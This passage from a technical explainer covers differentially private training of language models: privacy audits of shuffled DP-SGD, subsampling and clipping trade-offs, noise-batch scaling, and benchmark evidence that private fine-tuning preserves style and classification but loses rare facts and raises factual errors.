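An audit runs an attack on a training procedure many times and converts the attacker's error rates into a lower bound on ε. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited 101 combinations of noise, batch count and epochs from two prominent papers on private training. For each combination, they ran a simplified version of DP-SGD ten million times, with an attacker who controls the gradients of all the records. About two-thirds of the combinations leaked substantially more than the Poisson analysis allows.

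The largest gaps were in settings from *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*. That paper does not mention shuffling, but Annamalai and colleagues found that its published code uses PyTorch's default data loader, which shuffles.

| Fine-tuning dataset | σ | Reported ε | ε found by the audit, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
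| QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 0.87 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The researchers suggest that language models showed the largest gap because developers chose small noise multipliers to keep them useful.

The audit refutes the reported guarantees, since DP has to hold against the strongest attacker. It does not show that anyone could extract this much information from the fine-tuned models. Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training of small image and shopping-data classifiers under weaker attackers. One attacker could insert the target's gradient and one other gradient per batch. On images of clothing, with a reported ε of 1, the lower bound on ε under this attacker was 3.46 for batches of 100 and 0.96 for batches of 1,000. When the attacker could insert only the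 target's gradient, the lower bound never exceeded the reported ε.

Incorrect shuffling leaks more information about the training data. Some programs shuffle only within a small buffer, and others form the batches first and then shuffle their order. When the reported ε was 0.1, the audit found an actual ε of at least 0.29 for a buffer holding a tenth of the data and at least 1.00 for batches formed before shuffling. A search of public code for non-private training found about 290 files that batch before shuffling and 10,800 that shuffle first.

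### Poisson subsampling with a size limit

The direct remedy is to sample the way the analysis assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* describes how to do this for datasets too large for memory, using many computers to assign records to batches. The software makes every batch the same size, B_max. It fills smaller batches with dummy records of zero weight, which do not affect the sum, and discards the excess records from larger ones. This method is called truncated Poisson subsampling, and Google used it to train VaultGemma.

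Discarding records changes the privacy calculation. Chua and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to δ:

δ_total = δ + T(1 + e^ε) · Pr[batch size > B_max].

They recommend choosing B_max so that the extra term is at most a hundred-thousandth of the target δ, before choosing σ. For the run in the table above with batches of about 1,000, this requires a B_max of roughly 1,260. About a fifth of each batch is then dummies, and the computing time spent on them is wasted.

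*Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) reduced this waste by analyzing batch overflows. In a full batch, an added record pushes out another one, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C. Ganesh treats each step as a mixture of two cases. If the other records leave room, the normal sensitivity C applies. If they already fill the batch, the sensitivity doubles, but the target is also less likely to be kept when records are randomly discarded. A PLD accountant can average the two loss distributions, weighted by the probability of each case, so the doubled sensitivity counts only to the extent that overflows are likely. Google's accounting library includes this method.

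The result depends on the number of records in the dataset, so Ganesh advises against using it under the add-or-remove rule if the same data will also go through other private procedures.

Truncation still raises ε sharply under Ganesh's analysis when batches are nearly always full. In the run with σ = 0.75, which has an ε of 1 without truncation, Feldman and colleagues found that this analysis gives an ε of about 15.5 at the highest batch efficiency they plotted. They propose adding a random number of dummy records before truncating. If the target is missing, one more dummy takes its place in the analysis, so only one entry of the batch changes even when the batch overflows. The dummies also hide the true batch size. The standard analysis assumes this size is secret, but a server can often observe it in distributed training. Before any truncation, adding an average of about 32 dummies per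 batch of 1,000 hides the size while raising ε by less than 1%.

Another option is random allocation, which assigns each record to a randomly chosen step in every epoch. Each record is therefore used exactly once per epoch, while Poisson subsampling leaves out about 37% of them by chance. In the calibration by Feldman and colleagues, random allocation needed almost the same noise as Poisson subsampling, with a σ of 0.74 instead of 0.75 for the smaller batches and 2.23 instead of 2.26 for the larger ones. Its batches still vary in size, and its privacy loss is harder to compute because the steps are no longer independent. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) addresses the speed of that computation.

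## Why do clipping and noise make a language model worse?

Clipping and noise harm training in different ways. Clipping biases the average gradient by changing its direction, and larger batches do not correct this. Noise is random, so it partly cancels out over many examples and steps. Raising the clipping norm C reduces the bias but adds noise.

### How clipping biases the gradient

Clipping shrinks a gradient that is ten times the clipping norm to a tenth of its length, so the average shifts towards the examples with short gradients. A larger batch would not have helped in the one-weight case above from Gaponov and colleagues, because the batch already contained every example when clipping reversed the direction of the average gradient.

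The bias from clipping depends on how much the gradients differ between examples. If all the gradients were identical, clipping would shorten the average without changing its direction. *Balancing Utility and Privacy* (2025) lists several published bounds, including one by Koloskova and colleagues in which the bias is of order s or s²/C, where s measures the spread of the gradients and C is the clipping norm. Setting C well above s therefore makes the bias small, but the noise grows in proportion to C.

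Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, calculated the best compromise for a single step. Let V be the sum of the gradients longer than C, U the sum of the same gradients after each is scaled to length 1, and p the number of weights being trained. Clipping replaces V with C·U, and the noise has an expected squared length of σ²C²p, so the expected squared error is

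‖V − C·U‖² + σ²C²p.

For a given set of clipped gradients, the error is smallest at

C = (U·V) / (U·U + σ²p).

The best clipping threshold C is smaller when there is more noise and larger when gradients are longer. Stronger privacy requires more noise, so it should favor a smaller C if the gradients stay the same. Rehn and colleagues often found the opposite in experiments that mostly fine-tuned image classifiers, and they attribute this to changes in the gradients. When the task is hard or the noise is strong, more examples keep long gradients, and a small C removes too much of their contribution.

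Developers of private language models usually choose a small C anyway. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* reports the best results when C is small enough to clip almost every gradient, and uses C = 0.1. Once C is below the length of the shortest gradient, every example has the same weight, however badly the model predicts it. Lowering C further shrinks the signal and the noise equally, and a higher learning rate can make up for that.

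Researchers have proposed corrections for the bias, but these have drawbacks. According to *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026), methods that keep a history of gradients need more memory and computation. Error feedback, which saves what clipping removes from the gradient and adds it back later, increases the variance because the saved part also needs clipping and noise.

### What happens to rare facts

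A model tends to have large gradients on text it predicts poorly, which can include rare names and numbers. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *ContinuousBench* that clipping therefore makes models learn style better than facts. They fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on about 200,000 articles and other texts about invented creatures. They then generated new texts with the fine-tuned model and trained a second copy of the original model on those texts.

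The test questions covered facts that each appeared in about 200 of the original records. The second model answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when the first had trained without privacy, but only 3.9% when the first had trained with DP-SGD at ε = 10. The generated texts still resembled the originals. Their score on MAUVE, which measures similarity between collections of text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. Models fine-tuned directly on the original texts with DP-SGD did little better on the questions, so most of the facts were lost during private training, before any text was generated.

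The role of clipping in this result is a hypothesis, because the experiment introduced clipping and noise together. DP-SGD scales a record's whole gradient by one factor, so clipping shrinks the contributions of the record's facts and style by the same proportion. Clipping can favor style only by shrinking the gradients of records full of rare tokens more than those of other records. Style has a simpler advantage because nearly all records share it, so their gradients for it add up. A fact found in 200 of 200,000 records can contribute at most about a thousandth of the clipping norm C to the average gradient, while the noise is the same as for style.

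Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, provide better evidence about noise alone. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 15 epochs on invented facts such as the capital of a fictional place. They kept C at 1 and varied σ:

- With σ = 0, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch.
- With σ = 0.5 (ε = 30), a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch.
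- With σ = 0.7 or more (ε of 13 or less), the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times over the whole run.

Adding noise therefore prevented the model from learning facts that it could learn with clipping alone. The thresholds are rough because the researchers tested only five facts at each frequency, and a different batch size would change the thresholds.

Ramesh and colleagues also studied how private training changes a model's predictions by fine-tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data was collected. Private fine-tuning spread the probability of the next token over more candidates. On the new articles, it also changed which candidates ranked highest, and the models made more factual errors. The ranking and the error rate stayed much the same on articles from the original training data.

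### How large the noise is

Over p coordinates, noise with a standard deviation of σC has a total length of about σC√p. Dividing by the batch size B gives the length of the noise in the averaged gradient:

σC√p / B.

Google trained *VaultGemma*, which has a billion parameters, with a noise multiplier of σ = 0.614 and an expected batch size of about 518,000. With C = 1, the noise added to the sum has a length of about 19,400. The table compares the actual batch size with a hypothetical one of 1,024 at the same σ.

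| Batch size | Noise in each coordinate of the average | Total length of the noise | Largest possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 518,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.0006 | 19 | 1 |

The signal is the average of the clipped gradients. Its length is 1 only if all the gradients were at least that long before clipping and point the same way, so in practice it is shorter. A smaller batch would allow a smaller σ at the same ε, but σ would have to be about 500 times smaller to keep the noise in the average the same.

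A model can still learn when the noise vector is longer than the signal. If the signal points the same way for T steps, its total effect grows in proportion to T, while the accumulated noise grows only with √T. The noise along any one direction also has a standard deviation of only σC/B, whatever the size of the model. In the second row of the table, the noise is long because it has small components in a billion directions, most of which may hardly affect the loss.

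### The noise-batch ratio

The σ/B in these calculations is the noise-batch ratio introduced above. Even without privacy noise, an average gradient has sampling error because it comes from a random batch. McKenna and colleagues report that the privacy noise outweighs this sampling error in most practical settings, so the noise-batch ratio predicts much of the effect of both the privacy level and the batch size. They could therefore train models with batches of 1,024 at 18 noise-batch ratios and use the results to estimate how models trained with much larger batches would perform.

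*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* uses a related quantity, the effective noise multiplier:

σ_eff = σ/q = σN/B.

The effective noise multiplier, σ/q, is the noise-batch ratio multiplied by the number of records N, so the two rank training settings identically for a single dataset. For a fixed ε and number of steps, the effective noise multiplier falls as the batch grows, then levels off. When σ is below about 1, a larger batch needs only a slightly larger σ, so the average gradient becomes much less noisy. When σ is well above 1, the privacy loss depends mainly on q/σ, so doubling the batch requires roughly doubling σ, which leaves σ/q about the same.

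The researchers also measured the ratio of signal length to noise length over the first 30 updates of several runs. Runs with a higher ratio produced better final models.

### Why ordinary training settings fail

Developers normally fine-tune language models with small batches and small learning rates. To test these settings under DP, the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 at ε = 3 on E2E, a dataset of more than 40,000 restaurant descriptions, each paired with a table of facts. They varied the batch size and learning rate while keeping the number of epochs fixed, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text on a scale from 0 to 100.

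The best models scored about 62 and used large batches and high learning rates. Small batches with small learning rates, the usual choice in training without privacy, did considerably worse. Large batches make each gradient more reliable, but with a fixed number of epochs they mean fewer steps, so each step has to be larger. When the researchers fixed the number of steps instead, larger batches almost always helped but took more computing time.

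These results contradict a rule that Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed in 2020, under which multiplying the batch size and the learning rate by the same number should leave performance almost unchanged. The reasoning works if σ grows with the square root of the batch size. If the batch becomes four times as large and the number of epochs stays the same, there are a quarter as many steps, each four times as long, so the signal moves the weights just as far. With twice the σ, the noise accumulated over the run is also the same.

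The square-root relation fails for small batches. On E2E, it failed when the sampling rate q was below about 0.4%, or batches of fewer than about 160 examples. If the batch size fell from 1,024 to 16, for instance, the rule would require σ to fall by a factor of eight, say from 0.8 to 0.1. At σ = 0.1, a single step that includes a record has an average privacy loss of 50 in the worst case, so no such run could satisfy ε = 3. The developer therefore has to keep σ much higher, and the small batch can't average out the noise.

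Rehn and colleagues found that with a fixed number of epochs, moderate batches can beat very large ones, especially on hard tasks that need many steps. As long as the square-root relation holds, a smaller batch provides more steps without adding to the accumulated noise. They therefore recommend shrinking the batch until that noise starts to rise, while making sure training has enough steps. They also advise tuning the batch size, clipping norm and learning rate together for each task. Most of their experiments used image models, but they also fine-tuned a small language model with LoRA.

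### Do larger models suffer more?

Since the length of the noise grows with √p, many researchers expected large models to do badly under DP. Theory seemed to support them. For convex losses, Bassily and colleagues proved in 2014 that the worst-case error of the best private method is of order

G·D·√(p ln(1/δ)) / (Nε),

where G is the limit on gradient length and D is the width of the region in which the weights must stay. Making the model eight times as large nearly triples this error.

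However, *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* reported that larger pretrained models did better at the same ε, even though the researchers had chosen the training settings on the smallest model of each type. The paper compared four sizes of GPT-2 on text generation and three BERT and RoBERTa models on classification. Training fewer weights did not reliably help. On E2E at ε = 3, LoRA trained about 0.15 million weights instead of 125 million, which makes the noise vector about 29 times shorter for the same σ and C. It still scored lower than full fine-tuning, at 58.2 compared with 61.5.

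Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* that a few directions account for most of the length of language models' gradients during fine-tuning. They proposed that noise in the many other directions moves the weights but has little effect on the loss.

They proved a version of this idea for convex losses. Suppose that for every k there are k directions that contain the whole gradient except for a remainder of length at most G_k. If G_k shrinks at least as fast as G₀/k^c for some c above 1/2, the error of DP-SGD is at most of order

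G₀·D·(√ln(1/δ) / (Nε))^(2c/(1+2c)).

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of parameters no longer appears in the bound, but the error falls more slowly as the dataset grows. With c = 1, it falls in proportion to 1/N^(2/3), compared with 1/N in the older bound.

The two results are consistent because they make different assumptions. The older bound applies to the worst-case loss function with the weights confined to a fixed region, and under those conditions it holds even if the gradients occupy only a few directions. Li and colleagues removed the restriction on the weights. Neither theorem covers the non-convex loss of a language model, so the observed pattern in the gradients is a plausible but unproven explanation for the success of large models.

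Pretraining also has a large effect. On E2E, privacy at ε = 3 lowered the BLEU score of a pretrained GPT-2 by about 8 points and that of the same network trained from scratch by about 50. A pretrained model has already learned the language, so it has less to learn from noisy gradients. Larger models have usually learned more in pretraining, so their better results do not show that size itself is harmless. McKenna and colleagues find that when a model is trained privately from scratch with limited computing power, the best size is typically at least ten times smaller than without DP.

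### A lower limit on the noise multiplier

Small batches fail because σ can't fall in proportion to the batch size. The minimum σ described earlier, which Ertan and van Dijk derive in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, is a general limit of this kind. For one epoch of shuffled data divided into M batches, at least one of these statements must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

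Here κ is the largest distance between the best attacker's ROC curve and the diagonal that represents random guessing. Multiplying κ by √2 gives the largest gap between the attacker's true and false positive rates.

The proof uses an attack by the usual worst-case attacker, who subtracts the other records' contributions from every noisy update. This leaves M numbers that contain only noise if the target's record was not in the data. If it was, the record shifts one of them by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The largest of M noise values is typically no more than about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so the attacker can usually detect a shift larger than that.

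If M is 10,000 batches and σ is below the limit of 0.23, the attacker's true positive rate can exceed their false positive rate by at least 45 percentage points. With Poisson subsampling, this minimum gap is about 29 points because some records never enter a batch. The limit on σ falls slowly as the number of batches grows, reaching 0.17 at 23 million batches.

Meeting the limit doesn't make training private. Ertan and van Dijk calculated ε for shuffled training on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small images), with σ exactly at the limit and batches of 128. They found that ε was at least 19.5 after one epoch and 103.7 after ten. The theorem covers only one epoch and assumes that the target's clipped gradient has the full length C.

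In practice, developers can reduce the noise-batch ratio with larger batches, but they can't rely on shrinking σ to make a private model accurate, because the theorem sets a lower limit on σ and not on the ratio. *VaultGemma* used a σ of 0.614, well above the limit of about 0.22 for its dataset and batch size, yet its averaged gradients contained little noise.

The experiments in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* show the same effect on a small scale. Each row of this table gives the accuracy of an image classifier after ten epochs on CIFAR-10, with σ set to the limit for that batch size:

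| Batch size | σ | σ/B | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 80.1% | 40.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.0006 | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 45.9% | 38.3% |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 raised σ but reduced the noise in the average gradient by about 70%, and private accuracy rose by 19 points. At a batch size of 4,096, ten epochs allowed only about 120 steps, too few to train the model well even without privacy. A text classifier with 136 million parameters lost less accuracy. With a batch size of 128 and 25 epochs, it reached 91.4% without privacy and 82.6% with it.

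These losses probably overstate how much noise at the limit harms the model. The researchers tuned the clipping norm with noise present, but they reused optimizer settings chosen for training without clipping or noise. The GPT-2 experiments show that settings chosen that way can work badly with DP-SGD. Ertan and van Dijk say that their results do not make private learning infeasible in practice.

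## How well do language models fine-tuned with DP-SGD perform?

Language models fine-tuned with DP-SGD classify text well and are good at putting information from the prompt into words, but they are bad at learning new facts from the private data, even facts that appear in hundreds of records. The evidence for their strengths dates from 2021, while the evidence for this weakness comes mainly from 2026, when researchers tested models on information that could not have been in the pretraining data.

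### The results of 2021

Until 2021, attempts to train large language models privately had produced either poor models or privacy guarantees too weak to offer much protection. For example, one group fine-tuned BERT with an ε of at least 100. Many researchers attributed these failures to the longer noise vectors of large models. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* challenged this explanation by applying ordinary DP-Adam, with carefully chosen settings, to pretrained models.

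On text generation, the private models came fairly close to non-private models trained on the same data:

| Task | Model | Measure | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions (E2E) | GPT-2 | BLEU, higher is better | 61.5 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| Descriptions of Wikipedia tables (DART) | GPT-2 | METEOR, higher is better | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Dialogue (Persona-Chat) | GPT-2 | Perplexity, lower is better | 24.6 | 23.6 | 18.5 |
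| Dialogue (Persona-Chat) | DialoGPT-medium | Perplexity, lower is better | 17.6 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| Dialogue (Persona-Chat) | DialoGPT-medium | Human rating, higher is better | 2.82 | 3.09 | 3.26 |

METEOR, like BLEU, compares a model's output with human-written text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 17 is equivalent to choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. At ε = 8, DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on conversations, had a lower perplexity than the non-private winner of a public chatbot contest, which scored 17.5. Its human rating was close to the non-private one, with overlapping confidence intervals. Human-written replies were rated 3.74.

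BLEU may overstate how well the private models perform. NIST and CIDEr, two other scores for overlap with human text, give more weight to rare phrases. On E2E at ε = 3, BLEU was 11% lower than without privacy, while NIST was 24% lower and CIDEr 27% lower. The scores use different scales, so these percentages only weakly suggest that private models lose specific wording before fluency.

For classification, the main comparison was with another private method, reparameterized gradient perturbation (RGP). RGP was then the leading method for private classification, and it reduces the noise by working with gradients in a much smaller space. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a model pretrained to fill in missing words:

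| Task | DP-Adam, ε = 3 | DP-Adam, ε = 8 | RGP, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 86.4% | 87.0% | 86.1% |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 86.4% | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 90.8% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.0% | 93.8% | 93.0% |

Part of this success came from rewording the tasks. Developers usually add a new, untrained layer to a model for classification, and under DP that layer has to learn from noisy gradients. The researchers instead followed each film review with "It is" and a blank, then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "awesome" and "terrible". This left the model less to learn because the task was similar to RoBERTa's pretraining. On SST-2 at ε = 3, the change raised the accuracy of the smaller RoBERTa-base from 86.1% to 91.9%. Choosing more suitable words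 for the blank improved private accuracy by one or two points, but made no significant difference without privacy.

Without the rewording, RGP still beat plain DP-Adam on QNLI and SST-2, but DP-Adam did far better than the earlier literature suggested. The RGP paper had reported considerably worse results for private training of all the weights. The 2021 team found a bug in how the published RGP code handled low-precision arithmetic. With the bug fixed, that code gave results on SST-2 similar to their own. Some of the evidence against DP-SGD on large models therefore came from a software error, and much of the rest came from using settings borrowed from non-private training.

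The ε values in both tables are too low because of the shuffling problem described earlier. A developer who uses Poisson subsampling instead would probably get similar scores at the stated ε, since the choice between the two methods made little difference to accuracy at the same σ in the advertising experiments by Chua and colleagues.

### Benchmarks that models can pass without training

The remaining performance gap between private and non-private fine-tuning depends on the test. Dong (2026) still calls it substantial in *DP-SelFT* and gives it as a reason for proposing a new method. The gap can look negligible on popular benchmarks, but newer models can do many of these tasks without any fine-tuning.

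Liu and colleagues measured how much room such benchmarks leave for improvement. They tested Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with four billion weights, with prompting alone and after fine-tuning on three kinds of data. One was DP synthetic text, which is generated under a DP guarantee to stand in for a private corpus. A developer fine-tunes a model with DP-SGD and has it write new examples. By the post-processing rule, anyone can then train on those examples without further privacy loss.

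| Benchmark | No training | DP synthetic text, ε = 10 | Non-private synthetic text | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment of business reviews) | 95.5% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 94.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| OpenReview (scores given to research papers) | 51.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 61.9% |

A private method could score 94% on IMDB without teaching the model anything. The half-point difference between private and non-private synthetic text therefore mostly reflects how little there was to learn, rather than a small effect of privacy.

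### Testing facts the model cannot already know

The experiment on invented creatures described earlier is part of ContinuousBench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in June 2026. A model can answer its questions only by learning from the supplied corpus. The same Gemma 3 model generates the synthetic text and learns from it. In many earlier tests, by contrast, a small model learned from a large model's text, so it could improve by picking up the large model's general knowledge. The researchers plan to replace the corpora every quarter, before new models can learn them in pretraining.

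The benchmark has two corpora, each with about 200,000 training records in the version they tested:

- **Geminon** is the corpus about invented creatures, with statistics modeled on Pokémon. The records include encyclopedia entries, field journals and comparisons. One question asks for the classification of a creature called Boreling, and the answer is "Frost Geminon". Each tested fact appears in about 200 records.
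- **News** contains articles published after the model's training data ends. One question asks who refereed the Asia Cup cricket match between India and Pakistan in September 2025, which at least 648 articles answer. The researchers counted an article only if giving it to a language model made the model answer correctly. The main test uses facts that appear in at least 200 articles.

The researchers chose frequent facts because DP should hide what is peculiar to one record, while a fact found in hundreds of independent records is knowledge about the whole population. The table shows how many questions the 4B model answered correctly:

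| Training | Geminon | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real text | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Non-private synthetic text | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| DP synthetic text, ε = 100 | 3.8% | 25.9% |
| DP synthetic text, ε = 10 | 2.9% | 19.6% |
| DP-SGD directly on real text, ε = 100 | 4.3% | 27.5% |
| DP-SGD directly on real text, ε = 10 | 2.5% | 21.3% |

The paper gives two inconsistent sets of scores for DP synthetic text. The table uses the paper's detailed results, while the paper's main text gives 13.7% at ε = 100 and 3.86% at ε = 10 for Geminon, and 20.55% and 5.79% for News. Both sets show that the model failed to learn most of what it could have learned from the corpus.

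Most of the performance loss comes from private training, not from generating the synthetic text. The News results are consistent with this, since training directly on the real articles with DP-SGD helped only slightly. Private evolution, which produces synthetic text without noisy gradients, did no better than leaving the model untrained.

Private training lowered the MAUVE similarity score by only 0.10 on Geminon, but on News the score fell from 0.74 to 0.43, so private training does not always preserve style well either. For comparison, two separate samples of real text from the same corpus score 0.87 on both datasets.

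Models learned facts better when more articles repeated them. On the 54 News questions about facts that appear in at least 800 articles, the untrained model scored 17%, and models trained on DP synthetic text scored 41% at ε = 10 and 63% at ε = 100. Training on non-private synthetic text gave 94%. These figures are rough because there are so few questions, but they show that a model can learn new facts through DP-SGD if enough records contain them.

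The researchers also asked about Geminon facts that appear in only one record. The 4B model answered 5.0% of these questions correctly after ordinary training on the real text and 0.8% after training on DP synthetic text. DP is meant to produce a low score here, but the result is weak evidence of protection because the non-private model also learned few of these facts.

### Why a larger ε did not solve the problem

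The model learned almost nothing about Geminon even at an ε of 100, which offers no meaningful worst-case protection. One likely reason is that ε rises very quickly as the noise falls. In the GPT-2 experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, lowering σ from 0.7 to 0.3 removed a little more than half of the noise but raised ε from 13 to 108. The 4B generator's validation losses on Geminon fit this explanation, at 1.51 for ε = 10, 1.41 for ε = 100 and 0.91 without privacy.

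The training method also limits how far the result applies. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, a clipping norm of 0.001 and 3,000 steps with at most 512 records per batch, which took about 5.3 times as much computing as their non-private training. Larger batches could have reduced the noise in the average gradient, but would have required even more computing. The benchmark therefore shows how DP-SGD performs in a careful run of moderate size, and it might do better with more computing power.

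DP itself does not require a model to miss these facts. A guarantee of ε = 10 for one record becomes ε = 2,000 for a group of 200, which is no practical restriction. An organization could list possible facts in advance and publish a noisy count of the records supporting each one. If each record could support at most ten facts, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation below 2 would be enough for ε = 10 at the δ used for Geminon, so a count of 200 would stand out clearly. Learning the facts with DP-SGD is harder because it works without such a list and must store each fact through many small, noisy changes to the weights.

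### Factual errors in generated articles

In the GPT-J experiment mentioned earlier, Ramesh and colleagues studied whether privately trained models make up false statements when they fail to learn a fact, rather than leaving it out. GPT-J suited this test because its pretraining data is public and ends in 2020. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 124 new articles about AI, 231 new articles about science and 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, most of which were probably familiar from pretraining. They then gave the model an article's title and had it write the article.

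A second language model split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real one. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported:

| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Only on articles from pretraining | 30.3% | 52.6% |
| On all the articles, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| On all the articles, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
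| On all the articles, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The private models were less accurate than the non-private one on both sets of topics. When the researchers treated each generated article as a separate observation, all four differences were statistically significant. When they compared the least accurate article that each model wrote on each topic, three of the differences were significant, but the one at ε = 16 on AI topics was not (p = 0.079).

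These differences are small partly because even fine-tuning without privacy raised accuracy by only four or five points over the original GPT-J. Many facts in the new articles also appear in just one or a few records, and DP is supposed to keep a model from learning those. The researchers included overlapping topics, such as the company DeepSeek and its chatbot, but they did not count how often each fact appeared. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence than ContinuousBench about whether DP-SGD can teach a model frequent facts.

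On AI topics, the private model at ε = 8 made about as many claims per article as the non-private one, 10.2 compared with 11.1. It filled gaps in what it had learned with invented facts, and sometimes repeated them from one article to the next. For example, AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms. The non-private model correctly described it as an AI model but wrongly claimed that it generates molecular structures. Both private models described it as a video game, and the one trained at ε = 8 credited it to invented or unrelated studios.

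Articles from the private models made less accurate claims than those from the non-private model, but they often had lower perplexity. A developer who checks only how fluent or predictable the text is could therefore miss the errors.

#### What human raters found

The automatic checker is imperfect, so five computer science graduate students also rated claims about AI topics to compare the non-private model with the one trained at ε = 16. The researchers chose 15 topics on which the checker had given both models at least 50%, and 15 on which it had given both below 50%.

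| Rating | Higher-scoring topics, no privacy | Higher-scoring topics, ε = 16 | Lower-scoring topics, no privacy | Lower-scoring topics, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Supported by the real article | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The raters found a larger gap in support than the automatic scores showed. They agreed fairly well with one another but less well with the checker, especially on text from the private model. The automatic scores may therefore understate the harm from private training. However, the sample is small, and the researchers tested only one value of ε this way.

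#### Why the model might prefer false answers

Private fine-tuning made GPT-J less certain about the next token and changed the ranking of candidates on new articles. To measure the change in ranking, Ramesh and colleagues found, for each model, the smallest set of tokens that together had 90% of the probability. They calculated how much the private and non-private models' sets overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 16, the overlap was 0.71 on articles from pretraining and 0.62 on new ones.

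The researchers suggest that DP shifts probability towards wrong answers on new topics. But the non-private model learned more from the new articles, which could also explain the smaller overlap. Its predictions on those articles would have moved away from the private model's even if noise had not favored any wrong answer.

They illustrated their explanation with a much simpler model that predicts each word from the one before it. They invented 25,000 possible statements about people, foods and places, made 2,000 of them true, and added noise to the model's counts of word pairs. More noise produced more false statements. Most of the possible statements are false, so when noise spreads probability at random, most of it goes to false ones. DP-SGD adds noise to gradients, not counts, so this example shows how the effect could arise but doesn't prove that it happens in GPT-J.

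#### How often a fact must appear

In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, Ramesh and colleagues counted a fact as learned when the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.5. GPT-2 without pretraining needed 30 repetitions per epoch to learn a fact even at ε = 1,311, and it learned nothing at smaller values of ε.

The pretrained model's threshold of 60 repetitions at ε = 30 applies only to this setup. The dataset had only 580 records, with five facts at each of six frequencies, so a fact repeated 60 times made up about a tenth of it. The batches were also small, at 64 records. At σ = 0.5, the noise-batch ratio was about 0.008, ten times that of a run with σ = 0.8 and batches of 1,024.

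### Which abilities survive private fine-tuning

The strong results of 2021 and the weak ones of 2026 are compatible because the tasks required different kinds of learning. One way to compare them is to ask how much of the improvement from training on real text a model keeps when it trains on DP synthetic text instead. The table calculates this from the results of Liu and colleagues for Gemma 3 4B at ε = 10:

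| Test | Improvement from real text | Share kept with DP synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 3.0 points | 77% |
| IMDB | 2.8 points | 63% |
| OpenReview | 10.6 points | 39% |
| News | 56.3 points | 10% |
| Geminon | 95.3 points | 2% |

The shares for Yelp and IMDB are rough because the improvements are so small, but the overall pattern is clear. Private training kept a large share of the improvement where the model needed only a small adjustment, and almost none where it had to learn thousands of separate facts.

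OpenReview is a useful test because the pretrained model is far from solving it. The task is to predict the score a reviewer gave a paper, which depends on general signs of approval or criticism rather than memorized facts. DP synthetic text gave 39% of the improvement that real text gave, and about 63% of the improvement that non-private synthetic text gave. DP-SGD can therefore teach a model something new when many records show the same pattern.

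The text-generation tasks of 2021 also supplied the facts in the prompt. A restaurant's name, price range and location come from the table the model has to describe, and the dialogue model receives a description of the person it has to play. Fine-tuning had to teach the model how to use this information, and every record in the dataset was an example of that. In Geminon, by contrast, only about one record in a thousand supported each fact.

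A hospital could reasonably use DP-SGD to train a model to turn a patient's chart into a discharge letter, if the chart is in the prompt. It should not expect the same model to answer questions about treatments described only in the private records. To find out which case applies, developers can test the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. If it already does the task well, a high score after fine-tuning is little evidence of what it learned from the private data.

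## Can a language model be pretrained with DP-SGD?

Developers can pretrain a language model with DP-SGD, but the largest published example has about a billion parameters and scores roughly as well as a non-private model from 2019. Pretraining is harder than fine-tuning because the model starts from random weights. Most progress has come from larger batches, which need far more computing power.

### Early attempts

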